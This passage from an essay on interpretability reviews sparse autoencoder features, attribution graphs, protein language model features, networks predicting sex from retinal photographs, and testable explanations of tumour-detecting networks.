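A random network still passes on information about which token it received. An autoencoder can extract this information as a feature, which a language model can then correctly describe as, say, "the word *Monday*". Most features in the random copies were of this kind. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, as one would expect if training had produced more abstract features.

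The word "Monday" is an entry in the input, so a feature that only indicates its presence is not inferred. A high description score shows that someone can say when a feature is active, but the network may have received that feature in its input rather than inferred it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put random numbers in the autoencoder. They first created artificial activations so they would know the correct features. Each list of 100 activations combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, which allows only a fixed number of active features per token, recovered 43%, so the failure depends partly on the type of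 autoencoder. This fourth type recovered 99.9% when all the directions were equally common.

They then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B while holding some of the weights at or near their random starting values.

| | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
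| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders may still have learned a good deal. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. It can then have a cosine of 0.6 with an entirely new direction. This is a large change, because random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have cosines of around 0.02 with each other. But Korznikov and colleagues are right that the usual scores hardly differ between these autoencoders and fully trained ones, so good scores don't show that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

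### What activates a feature and what it does

A description might predict a feature's activity perfectly but its effects poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested Bills and colleagues' descriptions of neurons on both. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how GPT-2 handled the concepts described.

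Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared two ways of describing a feature, from the text that activates it and from the tokens it makes more likely. To test how well a description captured a feature's effect, they amplified the feature while a language model wrote text, did the same for two random features, and asked another language model which of the three sets of text fitted the description. Descriptions based on activating text were better at predicting the feature's activity but generally worse on this test, with gaps of up to 15–30%. Combining both kinds of description usually worked best. For example, one feature was active on sentences about business and competition and made words about war more likely. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which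 neither would suggest alone.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored each feature for how well the tokens associated with its direction matched the tokens that activate it, and for how much amplifying it promoted those associated tokens. Features rarely scored highly on both. Early layers of Gemma 2 mostly had features that detect words, while later layers had features that produce them. A feature for "primary" was active on that word, but amplifying it never made the model write sensibly about anything primary, and at high strength the model repeated "school". Unrelated tokens activated a feature for "hair", but amplifying it moderately led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

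Arad and colleagues use this to defend sparse autoencoders against AxBench, a benchmark on which they had done badly at steering a model towards a chosen concept. AxBench had reported scores of 0.191 in one layer and 0.140 in another. Arad and colleagues' method raised these to 0.293 and 0.387 without any selection of features, and to 0.546 and 0.470 when they kept only features with a strong effect on output. Selection therefore explains only part of the improvement, and asking the model to write about the concept still scored higher, at above 1.07. Still, the results show that some features have the effects people expect, although researchers need to test for those effects instead of inferring them from the text that activates a feature.

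### Using features to explain an answer

Attribution graphs use the activity of features to explain what a model writes, rather than explaining why a feature is active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds them with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder learns to imitate the calculation that turns a layer's input into its output, instead of reconstructing the layer's activations. Substituting the transcoder for the parts of a model it imitates gives a replacement model made of more readable features. In a test on an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for 50% of prompts.

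To study a single prompt, they add corrections that make the replacement's output match the original exactly. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how the model moves information between tokens. The input to each feature, before a threshold decides whether the feature is active, is then a sum:

*h*ₜ = Σ *a*ₛ · *w*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the activity of an earlier feature and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of its connection to feature *t*. Prompt tokens and the corrections contribute in the same way. If a feature that promotes "Austin" gets 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 1 = 3 from a "say a capital" feature and −1 from everything else, its input is 4. The graph shows each contribution as an arrow.

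*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" more directly.

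Lindsey and colleagues then changed the activity of these features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled the features before running these tests, so they could not fit the labels to the results.

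Other graphs suggest that the model plans rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the next line, and suppressing or replacing them changed how that line was likely to end.

These cases are successes from a larger set. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also do not explain why the model moves information from one token to another. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small network with known workings in which the transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. This error would hide a step like Texas rather than invent one, and the California test in the original model is good evidence that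 the Texas step is real.

### The direction and the property

"The Texas feature" can mean a direction in the network's activations or a property of the prompt, namely that it concerns Texas. Training fixes the direction, and the prompt determines only how active it is, so the direction can't be inferred from the prompt. The property is an inferred feature because the prompt mentions only Dallas, and the network infers from this that the prompt concerns Texas.

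This also limits what one can conclude from repeated training. Paulo and Belrose trained new autoencoders on the same, unchanged language model. If a direction does not reappear, there is reason to doubt that the autoencoder found a natural part of the network. But the network may still respond to the property in the description, and one can check that directly with new text.

Some directions don't seem to respond to any property of the text that can be described without mentioning what the model is about to write. For example, the "hair" feature could be said to detect contexts in which "hair" is a likely next word, but this describes the model's prediction more than the text.

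Automated description explains a direction's activity partly by citing a property of the prompt. For example, a direction is active on a prompt because the prompt concerns Texas. The property becomes the thing to be explained when someone asks why the network responds to it. For Texas, part of the answer is presumably that many sentences in the training data are easier to complete with information about which state they concern. Austin is associated with Texas in the world because the state government sits there, which is a fact about Texas rather than Claude.

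### Features as parts of a mechanism

Philosophers of science call an explanation mechanistic if it identifies a system's parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the system's behaviour. For example, a physiologist explains blood circulation by describing the heart's chambers and valves. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should explain complex networks the way biologists explain organisms, by breaking a behaviour down into simpler functions (decomposition), finding the part that performs each function (localisation), and rebuilding the system from what they have learned (recomposition).

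Their main example is a group of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues traced these units back through five layers and found that units for edges feed into units for lines, which feed into units for curves. They tested the units on artificial curves with different fills and colours to check whether they responded only to certain curved objects. They then set the weights of a new network by hand to match their account, and it responded to the same images in much the same way. This is stronger evidence than a good description score, because a mistake about how the parts work together would probably have made the new network respond differently.

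A mechanistic explanation usually starts from the behaviour of a whole system and uses features to explain it. But the same mechanism can also explain a feature in terms of other features. The curve detectors help to explain how InceptionV1 classifies images, and the units for lines and edges help to explain the curve detectors. Similarly, in attribution graphs, the Texas features partly explain the answer "Austin", and the Dallas features explain the activity of the Texas features. This explains how the network computes a feature, but it doesn't explain why training produced the feature or why it is useful for predicting the world.

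Rabiza extends this approach to sparse autoencoders, whose features he treats as candidates for the parts of a language model. Localisation requires committing to the claim that something in the system actually performs the function. The results of Paulo and Belrose complicate this, because if two equally good autoencoders divide the same layer differently, it is unclear which has found the parts. Rabiza wrote in 2024 that the features had proved universal across a range of models, which now seems too optimistic. However, he also accepts "mechanism sketches" that leave out some structural detail, and the reproducible regions found by Gerasimov and colleagues might serve as parts in such a sketch.

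Kästner and Crook also reply to Boge's worry that people may lack the concepts to understand what a network has learned. They regard inventing concepts as a normal part of science and see little reason to think that networks contain structure too alien for humans to grasp. The history of biology partly supports them, but it does not show how long inventing the necessary concepts might take in a particular case. Rabiza is more cautious and accepts that someone could identify a network's parts and still be unable to make sense of them, because networks often rely on subtle statistical patterns that do not match intuitive concepts.

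### Features in protein language models

Proteins allow a stricter test of feature descriptions, because biologists have spent decades recording what the parts of proteins do. A protein language model treats amino acids as tokens and learns to predict them from the rest of the chain. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on each of the six layers of a small version of the model ESM-2, turning 320 neurons per layer into 10,420 features. They compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in the protein database Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and structural motifs.

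In ESM-2, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a biological annotation from a database, covering up to 143 kinds of annotation. At most 46 neurons in a layer matched one, covering 15 kinds. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no features matched these annotations, although hundreds still responded to a particular amino acid. Heap and colleagues likewise found features for single tokens in random language models. Database annotations can therefore be used to distinguish trained networks from random ones, while description scores often cannot.

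The standard for a match was fairly generous. Precision is the proportion of the amino acids activating a feature that have the annotation, and recall is normally the proportion of annotated amino acids that activate the feature. One feature was active at two positions in a type of enzyme region hundreds of amino acids long, with a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.011. Simon and Zou instead counted a whole region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the recall to 1. This is reasonable for a feature that detects a characteristic part of a region, but such a feature does not respond to everything the annotation covers.

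Annotations matched fewer than 20% of the features. For the others, Simon and Zou had a language model write descriptions and tested whether these predicted how active the features would be in other proteins. They also used features to propose missing annotations. If a feature is active at known binding sites and also at an unmarked site in another protein, the database may have missed a binding site there. The feature could also incorrectly indicate a binding site in that protein, and comparing it with the database can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

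Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, made more use of laboratory data. They changed how the autoencoder was trained so that features tend to be active on several amino acids close together, since the amino acids in a functional motif are often close together. For each of 270 experimentally verified motifs, they picked the feature that best separated amino acids inside the motif from those outside it. The median AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Choosing the best of 40,960 features makes some good matches likely by chance, so they left out motifs with fewer than 20 verified amino acids. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is a fairer test than the 0.88 alone, because both autoencoders had the advantage of this choice.

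One of these features responds to a motif near the end of certain proteins, where an enzyme called Csk attaches a phosphate group to the amino acid tyrosine. The feature is most active on that tyrosine. Biologists can also help explain why a model would learn this feature. Csk can't attach the phosphate if the tyrosine is missing, which is a plausible reason why the pattern recurs across related proteins, and recognising recurring patterns helps a model predict amino acids.

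Hou and colleagues also used laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the stability of 412 protein domains, which are parts of proteins that fold into a compact structure. They selected 1,404 features that helped predict these measurements. On domains they had not used for the selection, the median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.61, while ESM-2 alone reached 0.43 across the whole set. This result is experimental support for the features as a group, but it does not show what any single feature contributes.

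There is less evidence for features that biologists did not already know about. Hou and colleagues used their features to design more stable domains, but evaluated the designs only by computer. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applies a sparse autoencoder to a model that predicts how much heat nanobodies (small antibody fragments) can withstand. Experts had to work out by hand what the features might mean. Some correspond to known stabilising factors, such as disulfide bonds, while others point to amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilising. These amino acids remain candidates. To confirm one, someone would have to make the nanobody with that amino acid changed and measure whether it unfolds at a lower temperature.

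## Sex predicted from photographs of the retina

Researchers at Google found that a network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists had no formula, labelled pictures or database entry to compare the network's feature with, though one of these existed for most of the features described so far. Several groups have since tried to find out which difference between the photographs the network relies on. If the difference is real, this case comes close to what Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans problem.

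### What the network predicted

Eye doctors can photograph the retina through the pupil. The picture, called a fundus photograph, shows the optic disc (the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels that branch out from the disc, and the macula (a darker area that provides detailed vision, with the fovea at its centre).

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on 1.78 million fundus photographs of 284,335 patients. Most came from a US screening programme for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The aim was to predict risk factors for heart disease. These are the results for patients outside the training data, next to those from guessing or always predicting the average:

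| | Measure | Networks | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoker | AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age | Average error | 3.3 years | 7.1 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | Average error | 11.4 mmHg | 14.6 mmHg |
| Long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) | Average error | 1.39 points | 1.67 points |
| Body mass index | Average error | 3.29 | 3.62 |

The network also predicted major cardiovascular events within five years with an AUC of 0.70, about as well as a standard risk calculator (0.72). Surprisingly, given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which 97% of the time.

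To find out which parts of the eye mattered, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that produce a heatmap along with each prediction. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 heatmaps for each target without knowing what the target was. For sex, they found that 78% of the heatmaps highlighted the optic disc, 71% the vessels and 50% nothing specific. The heatmaps didn't show whether the size, colour or edge of the disc mattered, or the vessels that cross it. The heatmaps for systolic blood pressure were no more detailed, but 98% of them highlighted vessels, which doctors already know are affected by blood pressure. The smaller networks were less powerful, so they may have missed some of what the main network used.

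According to Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians knew of no distinct differences between male and female retinas in fundus photographs. To test this, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs, each with one male and one female eye, and asked them to pick the male one. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. A group of 31 people who had never worked with fundus photographs scored 52.0%. The network's 97% is also for pairs, so the figures are directly comparable.

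### Where the information is

Korot and other clinicians trained a network to predict sex without writing any code, and it reached an AUC of 0.93 on UK Biobank photographs. On 252 photographs from a London eye hospital, it was right 78.6% of the time. It did worse on eyes with disease at the fovea (69.4%) than on the others (85.4%), which suggests that the fovea matters, though diseased eyes may also differ from the mostly healthy training data in other ways. It was also right for 77.0% of 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess.

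Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained a network that predicted sex correctly 82.9% of the time. They then covered parts of each photograph with a grey square and recorded how the network's score changed. In 120 photographs, covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of cases, and covering the centre of the macula had a strong effect in about half. They marked the disc and the fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of these marks and the distance between them hardly separated men from women. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, they noticed the angles between the main vessels, which they then found to be correlated with sex.

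Another approach is to restrict what a network can use. A BagNet scores small patches of a photograph separately and averages the scores, so it cannot use relations between distant parts of the eye. One BagNet trained on UK Biobank photographs predicted sex about as well as Inception-v3, the type of network that achieved the 0.97. Delavari and colleagues note that most of its evidence for "male" came from the optic disc and most of its evidence for "female" came from the macula. Because a small patch does not contain both the disc and the fovea, the distance between them can't be essential to predicting sex this well. The network could still use the number of vessel branches, since the total is the sum of the counts in each patch.

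### Changing the predicted sex

Instead of asking where the information is, one can alter a photograph until the network changes its answer and then look at what is different. The result is a *counterfactual image*. Simply following the network's gradient rarely works, because a change too faint for people to see is often enough, as with adversarial examples. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion*, get around this with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from images:

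1. Add noise to the photograph, but stop halfway, so that its main structure survives.
2. Have the diffusion model remove the noise in small steps, which produces a realistic retina.
3. At each step, push the image towards a higher score for the target class, with a penalty for moving away from the original.
4. Compare the finished image with the original.

The push combines the gradients of an ordinary classifier with those of a second classifier trained to withstand adversarial changes. The second classifier is less accurate, but its gradients correspond better to things people can see.

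Ilanchezian and colleagues used the method on eye diseases, not sex, and specialists could not reliably tell the generated images from real ones. But the second classifier and the diffusion model both bias the method towards visible changes. If a network recognises sex partly by non-robust features, the images might show little of them and give people too simple an idea of what the network uses.

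Delavari and colleagues used a simpler technique, repeatedly changing real photographs to raise a network's output for "male" or "female". The male versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper and more prominent. The female versions gained no tubes, and their discs faded. The tubes may be an artefact, because Ilanchezian and colleagues report that an older method made diseased eyes look "healthy" by covering the damage with unnatural vessels. But an artefact of the technique alone would probably have appeared in the female versions too.

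### From pictures to measurements

Delavari and colleagues used their impressions of these pictures only to form hypotheses. They tested 14 hypotheses about measurable differences on 100 new photographs, and nine differences were significant. They retested those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and confirmed five. The effect sizes below are differences between the male and female averages, divided by the standard deviation.

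| In male eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More vessel junctions | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel area in the upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Larger optic disc (not confirmed) | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The effects were much smaller in the second test. The second set was necessary because picking the most promising results from a small sample also picks those most inflated by chance. Men averaged 349 junctions and women 333, with a standard deviation of about 56. If one eye came from a man and the other from a woman, guessing that the eye with more junctions was the man's would be right about 58% of the time.

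Junctions, branches and total length largely measure the same thing, so the five differences are fewer than five separate findings. The last two confirmed differences only just reached significance. The test also treated the 400 photographs as independent, although they came from 297 patients. An earlier version of the study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), started from a different network and reports the same five differences, but it relies on the same photographs.

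These measurements are evidence that men's and women's retinas differ, but only indirect evidence that the network uses these differences. The altered pictures showed thicker vessels, while the confirmed differences mostly concern how many vessels there are and how they branch. The final tests compared men's eyes with women's eyes but did not check whether the network's answer depends on any of the five quantities. The network was also fairly weak, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 after training on 3,306 photographs, so it may have missed much of what the network of Poplin and colleagues had learned.

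### Teaching people to tell

Delavari and colleagues then gave both groups about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the differences followed by 50 practice pairs with the correct answers. On 100 further pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

Delavari and colleagues point out that people now did about as well as the network, and suggest that they had learned to use the same cues. But people could reach a similar score using different cues. Even if the five differences were independent and people judged each one perfectly by eye, their score would be only about 65%. Several overlap, so the true limit is probably lower. Either the test photographs showed clearer differences than the 400 used for verification, or people learned something else from the practice pairs. Testing a group that practised with feedback but never saw the presentation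 would have helped to show which.

In an earlier, less successful attempt, Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online with a tutorial on vessel angles and 50 practice photographs. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54%, although the best reached around 70%. Judging single photographs is harder than choosing from a pair, but 54% on single photographs corresponds to only about 56% on pairs.

### How much the known differences explain

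Takehiro Yamashita's group in Japan has made the most thorough measurements, starting with properties that ophthalmologists had already named. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) combine 42 measurements of vessel angles, disc shape and position, and colour into a score between 0 (masculine) and 1 (feminine). Compared with men, women have more oval discs, main vessels closer to the fovea and a greener area around the disc. In 1,653 eyes of people aged 40 or over, the score predicted sex with an AUC of 0.804, which they report as 80.4% accuracy, compared with the network's AUC of 0.97.

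These figures are further apart than they look. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where *d* is the distance between the male and female averages in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUC of 0.804 corresponds to a *d* of about 1.2, and 0.97 to about 2.7. Independent cues combine by adding the squares of their separate values of *d*. By that measure, the 42 measurements contain about a fifth of the evidence that the network extracts (1.2² is about 1.4, and 2.7² about 7.3). This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies used different populations and cameras. Yamashita and colleagues themselves say that the features responsible for the network's predictions remain elusive.

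### One strong cue or many weak ones

The missing evidence could come from a single strong difference that nobody has thought to measure, or from many weak ones. The results below, calculated with the same formula, show how quickly weak differences would add up if they were all independent and each had an effect size of 0.3, like the number of junctions.

| Number of cues | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
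| 10 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.86 |
| 80 | 0.97 |

Several findings suggest that networks use many cues to predict sex. Every difference that Delavari and colleagues confirmed is small. Networks can also do without some cues, since Dieck and colleagues' network still did well when they adjusted the photographs in a way that evened out the colours. Its predictions for adjusted and unadjusted photographs overlapped little, so colour probably carries information of its own. A network that correctly predicts sex in 77% of the photographs too poor for specialists to assess is unlikely to depend on a single fine detail.

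The cues a network uses may also depend on whose eyes are in the data. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 2,071 photographs of eyes with diabetic damage, after matching men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity. The better network had an AUC of 0.75. Its heatmaps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, whereas in healthy eyes the highlighted regions had been similar for both sexes. The damage may therefore differ between women and men, but the study does not identify the features involved.

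None of this rules out one dominant cue. Researchers could look for it with data planing, removing one known difference between the sexes after another. Accuracy would drop sharply when they removed a dominant cue, and gradually if there were only weak ones.

### The three questions

The feature the network uses to predict sex is only partly known. Men and women differ on average in their retinal vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it, and these differences account for a minority of the network's success. The network probably uses them, but this is unproven.

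In general terms, the network came to use the signal because training rewarded anything in the photographs that helped to separate men from women. That could include things outside the eye. Dieck and colleagues mention a suggestion, which they call whimsical, that the network was detecting traces of mascara. Testing the network at another hospital would not rule this out, since women wear mascara there too. The measured differences in anatomy are better evidence that at least part of the signal comes from the retina.

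There are only hypotheses about why the inferred feature is associated with sex. In most of women's cells, one of the two X chromosomes is inactive, and which one it is varies from cell to cell. Dieck and colleagues wondered whether this variation leaves a visible pattern in the retina. They gave their network 36 retinal photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome, and it classified 33 of them as female. A second X chromosome is therefore not necessary for the network to classify a retina as female.

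Yamashita and colleagues suspect that sex hormones cause the retinal differences between the sexes, because measurements of the retina predicted sex with 56.3% accuracy in children aged 8.5 and 73.1% at 11.5, around the start of puberty. They also found more feminine scores among women over 50 with diabetes or high blood pressure. But when they analysed all the factors together, only sex was related to the score. They have not compared the score with hormone levels.

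Eye shape is another possible explanation. In both sexes, longer eyes have more masculine scores, and men's eyes are longer on average. But length cannot explain why the main vessels lie closer to the fovea in women, because longer eyes also have vessels closer to the fovea. Dieck and colleagues cite a finding that women's eyeballs are shaped more like a rugby ball, which might bring the vessels together.

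### What would be left to explain

If the network relies on dozens of weak cues, "the feature" could mean any one of them or their weighted sum. Each cue can be a thing to be explained, like the glazier's area. For instance, biology could explain why men's retinal vessels have more junctions, but even a complete explanation would account for very little of the network's accuracy.

The weighted sum accounts for all of it, and in a sense it is an inferred feature too, since area is also a combination of other quantities. But area can be defined without mentioning the network, and it matters for things other than the price, such as how much glass to order. The sum of 80 cues may have no definition except its list of weights, so saying that the network answered "male" because this sum was high would do little more than repeat the answer.

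The sum would be more worth explaining if many of the cues had a common cause, because a single account, such as one of how hormones affect the eye, might then cover dozens of them. But hormone levels also vary among men and among women, so cues that depended on them would tend to vary together within each sex. Such cues would repeat much of the same evidence, and the network would need more than 80 of them to reach 0.97. A cause that is the same for everyone of one sex would not have this effect.

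## Tumour images and drug compounds: testing explanations with further experiments

Hormones or the shape of the eye might explain why men's and women's retinas differ. Both ideas fit some of the measurements, but people can usually think of a story that fits what they already know. Boge and Mosig argue that if someone uses XAI to explain something in the world, the explanation should also make testable predictions. They discuss two studies of cancer tissue and one of drug compounds.

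They take this requirement from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that an explanation must make predictions possible, though it need not be a prediction itself. Boge and Mosig have in mind the "just-so stories" that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised in evolutionary biology. A biologist who assumes that every trait is useful can always propose another use when the first turns out to be wrong. Boge and Mosig do not reject all such explanations, because biologists have successfully tested particular claims about adaptation. They want each explanation to be precise enough that researchers can say what result would count against it.

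### A second experiment on the same sample

Researchers normally test a network on more data of the same kind as its training data. If all of this data contains the same artefact, it can mislead both the network and the people interpreting it. Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models*, propose a procedure that goes back to the object behind the data (Mosig is an author of this paper too):

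1. Take a sample, such as a thin slice of tissue.
2. Record data *x* from it, such as a microscope image.
3. Have a network predict a label *y*, such as "cancer".
4. Obtain an interpretable representation *h* as well, such as a map of where in the image the network is active.
5. Use knowledge of the field to form a hypothesis that connects *h* with the sample, for instance that the active regions contain tumour.
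6. Work out what a different kind of experiment on the same sample should show if the hypothesis is true.
7. Carry out that experiment.

By their definition, the hypothesis in step 5 is the explanation, and the map is only a means of arriving at it.

In a stricter version, the network first calculates *h* and then derives the label from *h* alone, so that *y* = *g*(*h*) and the label has to depend on *h*. Without this restriction, *h* could match something real that has no influence on the label, as when the glazier's network encodes the diagonal of a pane without using it.

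### Measuring explanatory power

Schuhmacher and colleagues call their explanations falsifiable. Boge and Mosig prefer to speak of degrees of support, partly because any threshold for declaring a hypothesis refuted is arbitrary. They use a measure of explanatory power from the philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger:

power(*E*, *H*) = [P(*H* | *E*) − P(*H* | not *E*)] / [P(*H* | *E*) + P(*H* | not *E*)]

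Here *H* is a hypothesis, *E* is new evidence, and all the probabilities take earlier evidence into account. The measure is 1 if *H* explains *E* perfectly, 0 if *H* is irrelevant to *E*, and −1 if *H* would perfectly explain the absence of *E*.

Suppose a network highlights regions in images of tissue. One hypothesis is that it has found tumour, and a rival is that it has only found bright pixels. A researcher assigns these probabilities of 40% and 60%, then stains the tissue to see whether the highlighted regions are tumour. She expects a match with 90% probability if the tumour hypothesis is true. If the rival is true, she expects a match with 20% probability, because bright regions are sometimes tumour.

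The overall probability of a match is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. The probability of the tumour hypothesis is 0.36/0.48 = 0.75 after a match and 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08, after a mismatch. The hypothesis's power to explain a match is therefore (0.75 − 0.08)/(0.75 + 0.08), or about 0.81.

| | Tumour | Bright pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before staining | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probability after a match | 0.75 | 0.25 |
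| Probability after a mismatch | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Power to explain a match | 0.81 | −0.57 |

A match makes the tumour hypothesis more probable than its rival, but the rival still has a probability of 25%. Boge and Mosig adopt Schupbach's stricter conditions for ruling a rival out. The two hypotheses must compete with each other and both explain the earlier evidence. One must then explain the new evidence almost perfectly, while the other explains its absence almost perfectly. The rival's power to explain the absence matters because a hypothesis that guarantees the evidence has an explanatory power of 1 even if its rival guarantees it too. In the example, the rival's power to explain a mismatch is only 0.57. If the researcher expected a match with 99% probability under the tumour hypothesis and 1% under the rival, the tumour hypothesis would explain a match with a power of 0.99 and the rival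 would explain a mismatch with a power of 0.97. A match would then reduce the rival's probability to 1.5%.

In a historical example, the botanist Robert Brown observed that pollen grains jitter in water. A vital force in the pollen could have explained this, until Brown saw the same motion in particles of inanimate material.

Such calculations depend on judgement for their probabilities and compare only hypotheses that someone has thought of. For example, if the network highlighted any region with densely packed cells, the stain might match just as well.

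### Tumours in unstained tissue

Schuhmacher and colleagues applied their framework to bowel cancer. Pathologists usually look for tumours in tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin, two dyes that make cell nuclei and their surroundings visible. The network instead received infrared images of unstained tissue. These images have 427 measurements per pixel, and nobody can interpret them by eye. Infrared imaging leaves the tissue unchanged, so the researchers could stain the same slices afterwards.

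They had 100 samples with cancer and 100 without, and set aside a quarter of each group for the final test. The training labels showed only whether each patch of an image came from a cancer sample, not where in the patch the tumour was. The network produces a map with an activation between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and a final unit averages the map over the tissue in the patch. The score for "cancer" is highest when this average lies between 5% and 95%. An average of 2% or 98% gives only 0.4. The lower score for averages above 95% discourages the network from marking the whole of every cancer patch. Since the score depends only on the map, this is the stricter version of the framework.

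The researchers hypothesised that the active regions are tumour and associated tissue. After the test slides were stained, a pathologist outlined this tissue, and the researchers compared the outlines with the network's maps using the Dice score, which is twice the number of pixels the two regions share divided by the sum of their sizes. The score averaged 0.63 (± 0.18) over 25 slides. The network distinguished slides with cancer from slides without it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999.

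Schuhmacher and colleagues report that the active regions consistently lay inside the outlined ones. If so, a score of 0.63 means the network marked a little less than half of the outlined tissue: 46 active pixels inside an outline of 100 give 2 × 46/(46 + 100) = 0.63. They partly blame the stained images, which are lower quality on the slides that infrared microscopy requires. Another possible reason is that marking 5% of a patch is enough for the highest score, so training would have done little to make the network mark the rest.

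These results count against the bright-pixel hypothesis, but the test was not entirely independent of the training. A pathologist had used stained slides to choose the training patches, so that every cancer patch contained at least 20% tumour-related tissue. The outlines on the test slides also included tissue without tumour cells if that kind of tissue does not occur in cancer-free samples. Training rewards the network for finding whatever occurs only in cancer samples, so the hypothesis that it detects tumour and associated tissue was likely to do well. Schirris (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, says that a good explanation should be hard to vary as well as open to criticism, and "tumour and associated tissue" is easier to vary than "tumour cells".

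As a harder test, Schuhmacher and colleagues suggest cutting out the active regions with a laser and sequencing their DNA. If the hypothesis is right, these regions should contain more mutations than the inactive ones.

They also trained a network on stained images. The stain could not serve as a second experiment because it was already in the input, so they compared the map with a pathologist's outlines instead. The Dice score averaged 0.66, compared with 0.55 for a feature attribution method applied to an ordinary classifier. Designing a network to produce a readable map may therefore work better than interpreting an ordinary network afterwards.

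Boge and Mosig conclude that the infrared study explains the model rather than the world. The staining is evidence about what the feature is, but doctors already knew why samples from cancer patients contain tumours.

### Microsatellite instability

The cells of some bowel tumours can no longer repair certain copying errors in their DNA. The errors accumulate in microsatellites, short sequences repeated many times in a row, so doctors call the condition microsatellite instability. Some of the damaged genes produce proteins that the immune system treats as foreign, and immune cells move into the tumour. Doctors test for the instability because it helps predict whether immunotherapy will work.

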